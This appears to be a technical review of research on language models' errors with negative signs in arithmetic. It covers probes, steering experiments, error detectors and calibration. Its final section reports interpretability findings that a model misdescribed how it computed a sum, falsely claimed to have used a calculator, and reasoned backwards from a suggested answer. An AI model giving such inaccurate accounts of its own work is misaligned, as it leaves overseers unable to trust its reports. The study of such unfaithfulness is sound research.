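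The examples helped much less with the sign. When both sign and magnitude had to be correct, four models got more answers right with examples than without, and four got fewer. Qwen3-8B gained only one correct answer, going from 10 to 11 out of 225. With ten examples, Gemma-2-9B got the magnitude right in 224 of 225 answers but never the sign. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 64.44% with no examples to 15.11% with ten, even though its accuracy ignoring the sign rose from 72.44% to 88.89%.

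### Checking the prompts and the scoring

Qwen3-14B's fall would be easy to explain if the solved examples all had positive answers, because the prompt would then be a small skewed data set of its own. The paper doesn't state which signs the answers had. If the researchers drew the examples from the balanced set, the fall would be much more surprising, because all ten answers would be positive in only about one in 1,000 prompts. Repeating the test with five positive and five negative examples would settle whether skewed examples explain the fall.

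The wording of the question may also be a problem. The paper's list of prompts gives the operation as the word "sum" or "difference", so a problem might read "3 difference 8 =". In everyday English, the difference between 3 and 8 is 5. A base model that followed this usage would leave out the minus sign without making an arithmetic mistake.

Two results count against this explanation. The gap persisted for −*b* + *a*, which is naturally phrased as a sum, although the paper doesn't give the wording of those prompts. The instruction-tuned models also gave signed answers, presumably to the same questions. Even so, a prompt without words, such as "3 − 8 =", would be a clearer test.

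The researchers extracted each answer with what they call a robust parsing mechanism, which they don't describe. It must have kept at least some minus signs, since the researchers marked 145 of Qwen3-14B's negative answers correct. It could still have missed others, for example if a model put a space after the minus sign or used a typographic minus instead of a hyphen. Reading a sample of the raw answers would be enough to check.

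The base models also answered at temperature 0, so they always wrote the most probable token. A model that gives the minus sign a probability of 0.45 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.5 will answer 5 every time, just like a model that gives the minus sign a probability of 0.001. Recording the probability of the minus sign would show how close each model is to writing it.

### What the instruction-tuned results show

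The instruction-tuned versions got between 88% and 100% of the negative answers right. Accuracy rose from 0.22% to 99.91% for Llama-3-70B and from almost 0% to 100% for both Gemma models.

The two tests differed in more than tuning. The base models could write up to 20 tokens, while the tuned models could write up to 500, which is enough to write out a calculation before the final answer. The tuned models also used their default system prompts and their developers' recommended sampling settings. The comparison shows that the tuned models can produce negative answers, but not how much of this is due to the tuning data and how much to writing out the calculation. Limiting the tuned models to 20 tokens would help to separate the two effects.

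After instruction tuning, OLMo-2-32B still failed on nearly 12% of the problems with negative answers, while the smaller OLMo-2-13B failed on fewer than 1%.

### Why the calculation is harder

For a model that writes the sign first and then each digit, a negative answer involves more than one extra symbol. Quirke and colleagues describe a left-to-right procedure for subtraction, which they derived from the internals of their small models. It begins by giving each column one of three values, where $D_n$ is the upper digit and $D'_n$ the lower one:

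$$MB_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_n < D'_n \quad \text{(borrow)} \\ 0 & \text{if } D_n > D'_n \quad \text{(no borrow)} \\ U & \text{if } D_n = D'_n \quad \text{(uncertain)} \end{cases}$$

The first certain value from the left gives the sign, with 0 for a positive answer and 1 for a negative one. When the operands are equal, every column is uncertain, so the model needs a separate rule for the sign.

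The sign then determines which of the two digit rules to use. The lower digit is subtracted from the upper when the answer is positive, and the upper from the lower when it is negative. This table shows both rules applied to two problems from the paper, keeping only the last digit in each column and adjusting for borrows. The correct digits are in bold.

| Step | 325 − 129 | 325 − 329 |
|---|---|---|
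| Column values, from the left | 0, U, 1 | U, U, 1 |
| First certain value | 0 | 1 |
| Sign | + | − |
| Digits when subtracting lower from upper | **196** | 996 |
| Digits when subtracting upper from lower | 804 | **004** |

The two problems differ in only one digit of the second operand, but the sign and all three digits of the answer are different.

The table also suggests a way to classify errors. A model that gets the sign right but uses the wrong digit rule would answer 325 − 329 with −996, while a model that only leaves out the sign would answer 4. For *n* columns, the wrong rule gives 10ⁿ minus the correct magnitude. Counting each kind of error would show whether a model has trouble with the calculation or only with the sign.

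However, an answer of 4 doesn't prove that the model compared the operands. The distance between two numbers is the same in either order, so a model could learn that 3 and 8 are 5 apart without encoding which comes first. Evidence that the models do encode the order must come from other tests, such as the probes that recovered the sign from their internal states.

Quirke and colleagues also found that one of their models begins to estimate the answer's sign after reading only the first digit of the first operand. With random operands, the answer is positive about 95% of the time when that digit is 9, but only about 55% of the time when it is 5. This shortcut is useful on average, but it can interfere with the full comparison of the operands. In problems such as 925 − 931, it pushes the model towards the wrong sign.

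### Small models that saw enough negative answers

The small models make it easier to judge whether errors on negative answers come from rarity or difficulty, because their training data are better understood. Quirke and colleagues' initial model did worse on negative answers, and rarity can't explain this if the operands were drawn uniformly.

The paper doesn't describe how the generator drew the operands. Before the researchers changed the data, 0.0001% of six-digit problems had identical operands, which is the rate expected from uniform sampling. Filtering out negative answers would have doubled that rate. So unless the researchers calculated the figure from theory instead of counting, the generator probably produced negative answers in about half of its subtractions. The researchers nevertheless responded to the errors by making negative answers more frequent.

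Subtraction was generally harder than addition for these models. Of the nine that learned both operations from scratch, seven made more errors on a million subtractions than on a million additions. The largest, with 13-digit operands, failed on 4,164 subtractions and 399 additions. Chance in training also greatly affected accuracy. Two models that learned only six-digit subtraction had the same size and number of training steps, but one failed on 2 problems in a million and the other on 3,889. These counts don't separate positive from negative answers, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the sign.

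### Two ways to write out the working

Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the comparison is difficult. They trained a small model to write out its working before the answer, and tested two methods of subtraction against each other.

The first method never asks which operand is larger. It subtracts column by column from the right, borrows where necessary, and lets the leftmost column go below zero. Applied to 325 − 329, it works like this:

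- units: 5 − 9 + 10 = 6, with a borrow from the tens
- tens: 2 − 2 − 1 + 10 = 9, with a borrow from the hundreds
- hundreds: 3 − 3 − 1 = −1
- result: −100 + 96 = −4

The second method is closer to what people learn at school. It first compares the operands and, because 325 is smaller than 329, rewrites the problem as −(329 − 325). The remaining steps are an ordinary subtraction with a positive answer.

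After training on 10,000 examples, the model that used the second method did considerably worse. Most of its errors came from misjudging which operand was larger, while the column subtractions that followed were correct. Lee and colleagues conclude that working should consist of simple steps. The first method uses only simple steps, but the second makes the model compare two entire numbers in one step.

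Both methods solve the same kinds of problem, so a shortage of negative answers is a poor explanation for the gap between them. The result also suggests that the second method might be easier if the working compared the operands one column at a time from the left and stopped at the first column where they differ. Lee and colleagues don't report testing that version.

### Weighing rarity against difficulty

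Difficulty explains the small models' errors fairly well but the base models' errors poorly. Qwen3-8B failed on 43 of every 45 single-digit problems such as 3 − 8, which require one comparison, no borrowing and one digit. It was nearly perfect on problems such as 8 − 3, and with five examples in the prompt it found the right magnitude for 96% of the problems with negative answers. Llama and OLMo write any number up to 999 as one token, so they don't have to switch digit rules between columns.

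The answer formats differ too. In Quirke and colleagues' data, every answer begins with a sign, as in +196, so the model always chooses between plus and minus. In ordinary text, positive numbers have no sign. A base model therefore chooses between a minus sign and a digit, and it can default to a digit when the evidence for a minus sign is weak.

Models could be leaving out the minus sign because negative answers are rare in their training text. If a share *q* of the subtraction answers in that text are negative, and a model has not learned to use the order of the operands, it will give the minus sign a probability of about *q* in every problem. If *q* is below one half, the model will always leave out the sign at temperature 0, so it will get the sign right on every positive answer and wrong on every negative one. Jobanputra and colleagues observed a pattern close to this in several models.

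The loss also gives the model less reason to learn the order when negative answers are rare. If the order fully determines the sign, ignoring it adds an average loss per subtraction of

$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The entropy of the answer's sign is 0.69 nats if half of the answers are negative, 0.33 if a tenth are, and 0.056 if one in a hundred is. Subtractions are a small part of the training text, so predicting the sign correctly has an even smaller effect on the total loss.

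However, the claim that *q* is small is still a conjecture without a count of negative answers in the pretraining text. A model that treated "difference" as an unsigned distance would produce the same pattern of scores. Frequency alone also doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-14B got 64% of the negative answers right and Qwen3-8B only 4%, since the two are from the same family and were presumably trained on similar text.

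In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found that a late layer in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B favours a minus sign over a plus sign, even where the text contains a plus. They suggest that this comes from written mathematics, where people write −67 for a negative result but almost never +67 for a positive one. This finding is compatible with the one above despite the apparent conflict, because a minus sign could be less common than a bare digit at the start of an answer and still more common than a plus sign. But Agarwal and colleagues haven't measured these frequencies either.

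One could count subtractions written out with their results, grouping them by whether the first operand is smaller and whether the result has a minus sign. This would give the share of negative answers, *q*, and show how often people write an unsigned result for a problem like 3 − 8. If *q* were close to one half, rarity would no longer be a good explanation.

### Tests of newer models

The instruction-tuned models in the original study mostly wrote the minus sign correctly, so the literature is too broad in treating the missing sign as a weakness of language models in general. For example, the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "sign blindness" and attributes it to a failure to learn the subtraction procedure.

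Agarwal and colleagues gave 48 subtractions, 25 of them with negative answers (such as 476 − 675), to instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 with between 14 and 72 billion parameters. The models wrote the correct sign in 237 of 240 answers, and all three errors came from Gemma. Even if all three were on problems with negative answers, Gemma would have had the correct sign on 22 of those 25.

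This was an easier test than the one for base models. The prompt asked for all the steps and told the model to put a plus or minus sign before the result, so the model was unlikely to omit the sign by default. The small number of problems also limits the conclusion. A model that gets 25 out of 25 right could still have a failure rate of up to 11%, by the formula used earlier for perfect scores.

Small models from 2026 still make many errors on harder signed arithmetic. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, fine-tuned two of them on 12,800 additions, subtractions and multiplications with operands of up to six digits. Granite 4.2 3B then scored 42.2% on 1,200 six-digit problems, and Qwen 3.5 4B scored 61.7%. These scores combine three operations and both signs, so we can't tell from them how much negative answers contributed to the errors. Larger models still make sign errors within longer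 calculations, such as the matrix problems in *LinAlg-Bench* (2026).

No published 2026 test appears to cover a frontier model on plain subtraction with negative answers. The test of GPT-6.1 Sol had no subtractions. The older instruction-tuned models do well enough on short problems that a current model would probably get nearly all of them right. An informative test would therefore need long operands that differ only in their last few digits, and it would need to be run both with and without written working.

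## Probing whether the model computes what it fails to write

A base model that answers 5 to "3 − 8 =" may not have computed which number is larger, or it may have computed this and then left off the minus sign. The answer is the same either way, so to tell them apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token.

### How a linear probe works

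A linear probe is a very simple model that predicts one property from those activations. To predict the sign of a subtraction, it takes the activations *h* from one layer and one token and calculates

$$p(\text{negative}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *w* contains a weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. A researcher runs the language model on many subtractions, saves *h* for each one and labels it with the correct sign. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the probe's loss on those labels, while the language model itself stays fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on problems left out of its training.

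The same method works for other properties, such as whether the model's answer is wrong, as in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). Probes can also predict quantities. Zhu and colleagues predicted the logarithm of an operand *x* by choosing the *w* and *b* that minimise

$$\sum \left(\log_2 x - w \cdot h - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where the last term penalises large weights.

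A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover a property, but not that the model uses the property to write its answer. Zhu and colleagues could read an operand's value at every later token in the question, so they tested whether the model used these copies. They ran an addition in Mistral-7B, ran it again with 9999 as the first operand, and copied activations from the second run into the first, one location at a time. Copying them at ordinary words had almost no effect on the answer, even though the probe could read the operand there. The answer changed when they copied early-layer activations at the operand's digits or late-layer activations at the last token.

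### Controls for a probe

The probe's test problems should contain only operand pairs that do not appear in its training data in any wording. If 3 − 8 appears in training in one wording and in the test in another, the probe may only need to recognise the pair. An activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so an unpenalised linear probe trained on 2,000 distinct pairs can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. Its score on the training data is therefore meaningless. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) makes the same point about probes for counting.

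Random labels can expose such memorisation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training a second probe on labels assigned at random. For subtraction, each operand pair would get a random sign that stays the same in every wording. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure, called selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random labels}}$$

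A probe that scores 100% on real signs and 95% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it could have memorised the pairs. However, this control is useful only when pairs repeat between training and test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for a task with random labels memorises the items it has seen and guesses on the rest. If every test pair is new, a probe trained on random labels will score about 50% whatever the activations contain.

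Another control is to train a probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the operand tokens before any layer has run. The sign of a subtraction is unusually easy to predict from these. Suppose the probe assigns a weight of −*a* to each first operand *a* and a weight of *b* to each second operand *b*. The weights add up to *b* − *a*, which is positive exactly when the answer, *a* − *b*, is negative. A linear probe can therefore get every sign right from the operands alone, without a language model.

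Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses the probe's direction. They added it to the activations in six middle layers of Mistral-7B, which should make the encoded answer larger. The model then wrote a larger number in 73% of cases, far more often than with their baseline. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but any larger number counted as a success. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515.

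Intervening on the final layer would be weaker evidence, because adding enough of the direction that raises the probability of the minus token will make any model write a minus, whether or not it has compared the operands.

### What the sign probe shows

Jobanputra and colleagues trained probes to predict an answer's sign from the final-layer activations of three base models that rarely write negative answers correctly. With single-token numbers, the probes' average accuracy over five runs was 100% for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and 99.66% for Llama-3.1-8B. With longer numbers, it ranged from 99.10% to 99.94%. The researchers conclude that the models encode the sign internally but often fail to express it in their answers.

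The paper doesn't report how the researchers divided the prompts between training and test, or any random-label, embedding or intervention control. Llama's five single-token scores are all multiples of 0.04%, which fits a test set of 2,500 prompts, a quarter of the 10,000 in the main experiment. If the researchers drew that quarter at random, about 99.6% of test prompts (1 − 0.25⁴) would have an operand pair that also appears in training in another wording.

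The main experiment had 90 operand pairs for Gemma and Qwen and about 2,000 for Llama. For each model, that is fewer than the number of values in an activation vector (3,584 for Gemma and 4,096 for Qwen and Llama), so memorisation could explain the probes' scores.

Keeping the pairs apart would rule out memorisation, but the probe could still be doing the comparison itself. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traced how a language model decides which of two numbers is larger. The model copies information about the first number to the position of the second and adds the two representations, each along its own direction. Its neurons then compare the numbers. If both representations grow with their numbers in a similar way, a linear probe could read the order from that sum before the model compares them.

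Close operands make a better test. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used probes to estimate two numbers separately and then compared the estimates. This did no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Probes trained directly to pick the larger number generally did better, and much better in four of seven open models. The paper suggests that those models make the comparison themselves. The direct probes may also have done better because training on the comparison puts more weight on close cases.

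About 13% of random pairs from 0 to 999 are that close. A probe that was at chance on those pairs and correct on the rest would score about 93.5%, well below Llama's 99.66%. This suggests that Llama's activations contain more than rough estimates of the operands, unless the probe had memorised the pairs. Accuracy on close pairs kept out of training would be more informative than the average over all pairs.

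The probe distinguishes 3 − 8 from 8 − 3, so the final layer must contain information about the order of the operands, not only the distance between them. But the layer could contain both operands without the model having compared them. A model that compared them correctly but took "difference" to mean an unsigned distance would also pass the test.

The models' answers also give some reason for caution. Without solved examples, all three models usually got even the magnitude wrong when the answer was negative, so most of their errors were more than a missing minus sign.

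*RepProbe* (2026) makes a stronger case for a failure at the output, using models that count repeated actions in videos. A model's output matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for each token, is linear, so it could use anything a linear probe finds there. In one test with small counts, probes came within one of the correct number 92.3% and 93.9% of the time for two models, while the models' own answers did so only 53.8% and 58.4% of the time. The models, rather than the probes, probably did most of the counting, because the count isn't written anywhere in the video, whereas a subtraction prompt already contains both numbers that determine the sign.

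*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a method that could test the output step directly, by decoding a model's fixed final activations with the output matrix from another stage of training. For subtraction, a researcher could decode a base model's activations with the output matrix of its instruction-tuned version. If minus signs then appeared for 3 − 8 but not for 8 − 3, the base model's error would lie in its output step.

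### Finding the layers that write a wrong sign

The instruction-tuned models studied by Agarwal and colleagues had a different problem, which was writing the wrong sign in the middle of a long calculation. One task was to find the determinant of a 4 × 4 grid of numbers. The usual method breaks this into four smaller determinants, multiplies each by a number from the grid, and alternately adds and subtracts the results. The other task was integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied:

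$$\int u\,dv = uv - \int v\,du$$

In one determinant, Qwen2.5-72B had to calculate 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83. It wrote a minus instead of a plus before the third term, −120, so it added 120 instead of subtracting it and answered 323. The rest of the calculation was correct.

Agarwal and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network such a sign comes from. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the output matrix converts the final total into a score, or logit, for every token. The logit lens does this conversion after every layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. At the token just before the sign, they measured the difference between the logit of the sign the model wrote and that of the other sign. A difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favor of the written sign.

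In the five main models, the lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. It did so in 72% to 97% of determinant errors and 70% to 100% of integration-by-parts errors, depending on the model. These figures exclude errors with a final lead below 2 logits, including 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors. Among all held-out determinant errors, the lead peaked in the last quarter in 52% for Mistral Small, 61% for Qwen2.5, 79% for Llama 3.3 and 95% for Phi-4. Gemma 3 had a stricter cutoff, and 43% of its errors peaked in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

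Correct signs also mostly settled late, except in Gemma's determinants, so a late peak doesn't indicate an error. In plain subtraction, the lead also peaked late in all 48 problems for four models, but in only 22 for Gemma.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a sign chosen earlier would have been visible in the middle layers. This doesn't follow, because the logit lens checks only the direction that the output matrix uses for plus and minus. Earlier layers could encode the choice in another direction, and a linear probe trained at each layer might find it.

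Direct logit attribution can measure each layer's contribution to the lead separately because the final total is the sum of the layers' outputs. In Qwen2.5's determinant errors, layer 75 added 1.74 logits in favour of minus when the model wrote a minus, and 0.72 in favour of minus even when it wrote a plus. Layer 79 of Llama 3.3 added logits in favour of whichever sign the model wrote, 1.13 for minus and 2.99 for plus.

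A large contribution doesn't prove that a component is necessary. The component with the largest attribution among those measured in Phi-4 was an attention head, which moves information between tokens. Removing that head had almost no effect.

### Changing the sign in Llama and Phi-4

To test whether the late layers cause the wrong sign, Agarwal and colleagues took the difference between the output matrix's weights for minus and plus. After rescaling, this gives a direction *d* that raises the score of minus and lowers the score of plus. They then changed the output *h* of two late layers:

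$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

At α = 1, this removes exactly the part of *h* that lies along *d*. The main results use α = 3, which reverses that part and doubles its size.

On held-out integration problems, the change turned 13 of Llama-3.3-70B's 14 minus signs at error positions into plus signs. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to almost 100%. For Phi-4, it changed 3 of 68. The table gives the results at α = 3 for both batches combined, except that Llama's determinant errors come from the held-out batch only.

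| Signs changed | Llama-3.3-70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Minus at an error, integration | 21 of 26 | 4 of 108 |
| Minus at an error, determinants | 42 of 121 | 6 of 173 |
| Correct minus, integration | 24 of 24 | 0 of 130 |
| Correct minus, determinants | 131 of 138 | 2 of 176 |
| Correct plus, integration | 0 of 46 | 0 of 66 |
| Correct plus, determinants | 0 of 72 | 1 of 23 |

In Llama, the change also removed nearly all the correct minus signs, so it would be useless as a repair. The direction represents minus as opposed to plus and doesn't distinguish wrong minus signs from right ones. A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs across the five models, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the network.

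The size of the leads explains much of the difference between Llama and Phi-4. Llama's lead averaged 14.6 logits in held-out integration errors, and the intervention lowered it by an average of 20.7 where the model had written a minus. Phi-4's lead fell by an average of 14.9 logits, but most of the integration errors examined in detail started with a lead of 28 to 32. About fifteen layers in Phi-4 contributed to the wrong sign, and the two that the researchers changed supplied only a fifth to a quarter of the contribution from layers of their kind. A much stronger change, with α = 12 in one layer, did reverse 29 of 40 signs.

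Locating the layers that write a sign therefore doesn't show how hard the sign will be to change. Phi-4 had the clearest late pattern of the five models and was the hardest to alter, as the researchers had predicted before testing it on the held-out problems.

A direction may still be relevant even if removing it does not change a sign. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether it is necessary, and similar information may remain elsewhere in the network. Even in Llama, removing the direction at α = 1 from five late layers only lowered the average lead in integration errors from 14.6 to 7.5 logits.

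These experiments provide little evidence that the models computed the correct sign but failed to write it. If the correct sign had been available in the layers that write it, copying average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones might have fixed many errors. When Agarwal and colleagues tried this in layer 79 of Llama, using correct solutions with the same written sign, it fixed only 8 of 189 errors.

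### Why minus signs can be both missing and surplus

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that some models have a default minus, learned from text in which negative results have a sign and positive ones usually don't. Their best evidence comes from the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, tested on 49 short arithmetic texts that gave a sign with the result. Layer 78 favoured minus by 3.44 logits when the written sign was a minus and by 1.23 when it was a plus, so it responded to the problem but favoured minus in both cases. In the instruction-tuned version, the margins on the same texts were 4.82 and 1.99. Tuning therefore strengthened an existing preference, which fits an origin in pretraining. However, the researchers haven't counted signs in any training corpus, and they compared base and tuned versions of only this model.

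They also point out that the errors they collected included 1,037 wrongly placed minus signs and 491 wrongly placed plus signs. This is weaker evidence for a default, because a model can write a wrong minus only where a plus is correct. Without knowing how many signs of each kind the calculations required, we can't tell which error was more likely at a given position. In Gemma, surplus plus signs were more common.

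The proposed cause also fits some of the errors poorly. A sign between two terms of a determinant is an operator, and writers don't leave out the plus in 345 + 120. The habit of writing positive results without a sign can explain a preference for minus before a result, but it can explain the errors in operators only if the model carries that preference over to them.

A model can default to a minus sign in some problems and still omit it in plain subtraction if the alternatives to the minus differ. After "3 − 8 =", the main alternative is a digit. Between two terms of a determinant, or at the start of an answer that must begin with a sign, the alternative is a plus.

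Suppose that, before processing the operands, a model assigns a 90% probability to an answer starting with a digit, 9% to a minus and 1% to a plus. If it doesn't use the order of the operands, it will start with a digit and leave the minus out of its answer to 3 − 8. If the format requires a sign, only minus and plus remain, and the probability of a minus rises to 90%. The model would then tend to write a minus even for 8 − 3. These percentages are invented, but they show how the same initial probabilities can produce both errors.

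Neither paper proposes this reconciliation, which is an inference from separate experiments on different models. The default also rarely determines the answer on easy subtractions. Agarwal and colleagues' tuned models nearly always wrote the correct sign when a plain subtraction required one.

A direct test would use one base model and the same subtractions in two formats, one that requires a plus or minus sign before every answer and one that doesn't. Recording the model's scores would show whether the minus usually scores lower than the most likely digit but higher than the plus. If the inference is right, requiring a sign will also lead to fewer missing minus signs but more wrong ones on positive answers.

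## Why a model misses errors in its own arithmetic

A model that drops minus signs or mishandles long carries could help a developer address these errors by judging a particular answer to be wrong, by having low confidence in every problem of an unreliable type, or by describing accurately how it reached an answer. A model can have any one of these abilities without the others, and researchers test them differently.

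### When the same error appears twice

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small instruction-tuned models short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. The correct solution states that 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. To introduce errors, the researchers replaced one or both of the 13s with another number from 10 to 19, such as 16. They generated thousands of problems from each of eight templates.

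A model scored a point only if it rejected the solution with the error and accepted the same solution without it. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and accepting every solution would score zero.

| Model | Error in the calculation | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
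| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models completed the equations correctly every time, so they could do the sums they failed to check. Rarity is also an unlikely cause, because single-digit additions must be among the most common calculations in any training text. The maths-tuned Qwen was almost perfect when the two written numbers differed and the worst of the four when they matched. One would expect this if it compared them with each other and never with the true sum.

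The researchers found attention heads, which they call consistency heads, that make this comparison. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B they are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of six such heads from a solution with mismatched numbers into a solution that contained the same error twice, and amplified them about threefold, the model rejected many more wrong solutions. This shows what drives the model's verdict, but it doesn't provide a way to find errors, since the copied patterns already contained a mismatch.

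Probes could reliably read the correct sum only from the higher layers, which is too late for these heads to use it. Each layer receives information only from the layers below it, at the current token and at earlier ones. A sum that is complete at layer 22 therefore can't reach a check in layer 12, even when the model reads later tokens. Phi-3 was the only model whose middle layers already held substantial information about the sum, and it was also the best at catching repeated errors. This is consistent with the explanation, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

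To test this, the researchers added the missing connection by hand. They took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's layer 22 activations at the first digit of the written result and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen reads one digit at a time, and every result in the test starts with 1. In the incorrect sum "5 + 8 = 16", the model's upper layers should contain a prediction at the 1 that the next digit is 3. Adding this prediction to the early processing of the written 6 lets the check use both the 3 and the 6.

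Accuracy on repeated errors rose by "around 81%". This presumably means 81 percentage points, from 12% to about 93%, because a relative gain of 81% would reach only 22%. Accuracy on single errors did not fall much. Similar changes greatly improved the maths-tuned Qwen and Phi-3 but helped Llama less. This may be because Llama has a single token for 16, so there is no point between the digits from which to take a prediction.

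The repair works because the upper layers contain the right answer. For types of problems that the model gets wrong, the same connection would pass a wrong digit to the check. The experiments cover only single-digit addition in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

### Detecting errors from the activations

With harder sums, researchers can test what a model's activations contain when its answer is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* studied Gemma 2 2B, which got 3,329 of 319,972 three-digit additions wrong, or about 1%. All but one of those answers had a wrong hundreds digit. The researchers selected 800 problems, balanced between right and wrong answers, and trained probes on the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

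In the last few layers, the best probes were about 92% accurate at recovering the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and over 90% accurate at recovering the correct one. Detectors trained to predict whether the two digits would match were right 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The probes probably weren't doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, other probes could read the digits of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the sum became readable only much later. The researchers conclude that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer, and that the model doesn't fully use this information when it writes.

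A detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would be less useful than it sounds, because the model gets only 1% of ordinary sums wrong. In 100,000 random sums, the detector would flag about 990 of 1,040 errors, but also about 4,950 correct answers, so five out of six warnings would be false alarms.

The detector may be recognising hard problems instead of errors. Suppose that all of Gemma's errors occurred where the tens digits add to 9, so that the hundreds digit depends on a carry from the units. About a tenth of the correct answers would also be to problems like this. A detector that flagged every such problem would catch all the errors and leave 90% of the correct answers unflagged. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would be 95% accurate without any information about whether a particular answer was right. Balancing right and wrong answers within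 each type of problem would rule this out.

The detectors also worked fairly well on written reasoning in a fixed format. The researchers took addition-only problems from GSM8K, gave them new three-digit numbers and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate, and detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on the same steps. When the model wrote its steps in free-form text, the best detector reached only 72%.

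In one experiment, the model also failed to correct most of its errors after they were flagged. A detector flagged 200 steps in the fixed format, of which 178 were wrong. The researchers told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation. With the most effective messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. With a message that announced an error and promised to add the numbers step by step, it corrected only 11.

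### Confidence in a whole case type

A model that can't identify individual errors could still be useful if it had low confidence on the types of problem it often gets wrong. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

In an early test, described in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) divided arithmetic problems into sub-tasks by operation, operand length and number format, then measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions from each. They used that accuracy as the confidence label for every question in the sub-task. They then trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 labelled additions, subtractions and similar problems, and tested its stated confidence on other kinds of problem.

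They sorted the answers by confidence into *K* groups of equal size and measured the average gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\text{acc}_i - \text{conf}_i\right|$$

The table gives this error in percentage points. Questions with several correct answers include naming a prime number below 208.

| Source of the confidence | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
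|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the trained model | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| One fixed number for every question | 31.1 | 8.5 |

GPT-3's stated confidence carried over best to questions with several correct answers, even though it found these much easier than the training problems (median accuracy was 65%, against 21%). Its stated confidence was too low on these questions, but closer to its actual accuracy than the alternatives were. On multiplication and division, stating the same number every time was more accurate than using the trained model's stated confidence. Another comparison in the paper gives the trained model's error on these problems as 10.6, which is still worse than the fixed number's 8.5. The fixed number had an advantage because GPT-3's average accuracy on these problems was similar to its average on the training set.

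Lin and colleagues conclude that calibration carries over reasonably well, but their results are mixed. The results are also for a model from 2020, so the method is of more lasting interest. It labels each training example with GPT-3's average accuracy across a whole sub-task, which can include several types of case. One example is 517 − 898 = −381, labeled with a confidence of 67%. If half the answers in that sub-task were negative, GPT-3 could have got every positive answer right and only 34% of the negative ones, or the reverse. The label would be 67% either way, so training on it can't teach the model which type is less reliable.

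Calibration scores, like overall accuracy, can hide errors on a rare type of problem. Suppose a model is 98% confident in every answer and gets everything right except the 2% of problems with negative answers. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but overconfident by 98 percentage points on the problems with negative answers. A developer can detect this overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from average confidence for each type of problem in a targeted test set.

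### Explanations that don't match the calculation

A model's explanation of how it got an answer may not match what it computed, so asking for one may not reveal the fault. In a study published in 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimates the size of the sum while another, working in parallel, determines its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95. But when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

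Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to learn its own way of adding. A model can also learn an accurate description of itself from text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture.

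A model's explanation can also be wrong about whether it did a calculation. On a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and its circuits suggest that it guessed. When the prompt included a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps that would lead to it. Asking a model to justify an answer already in the prompt is therefore a poor way to check the answer.

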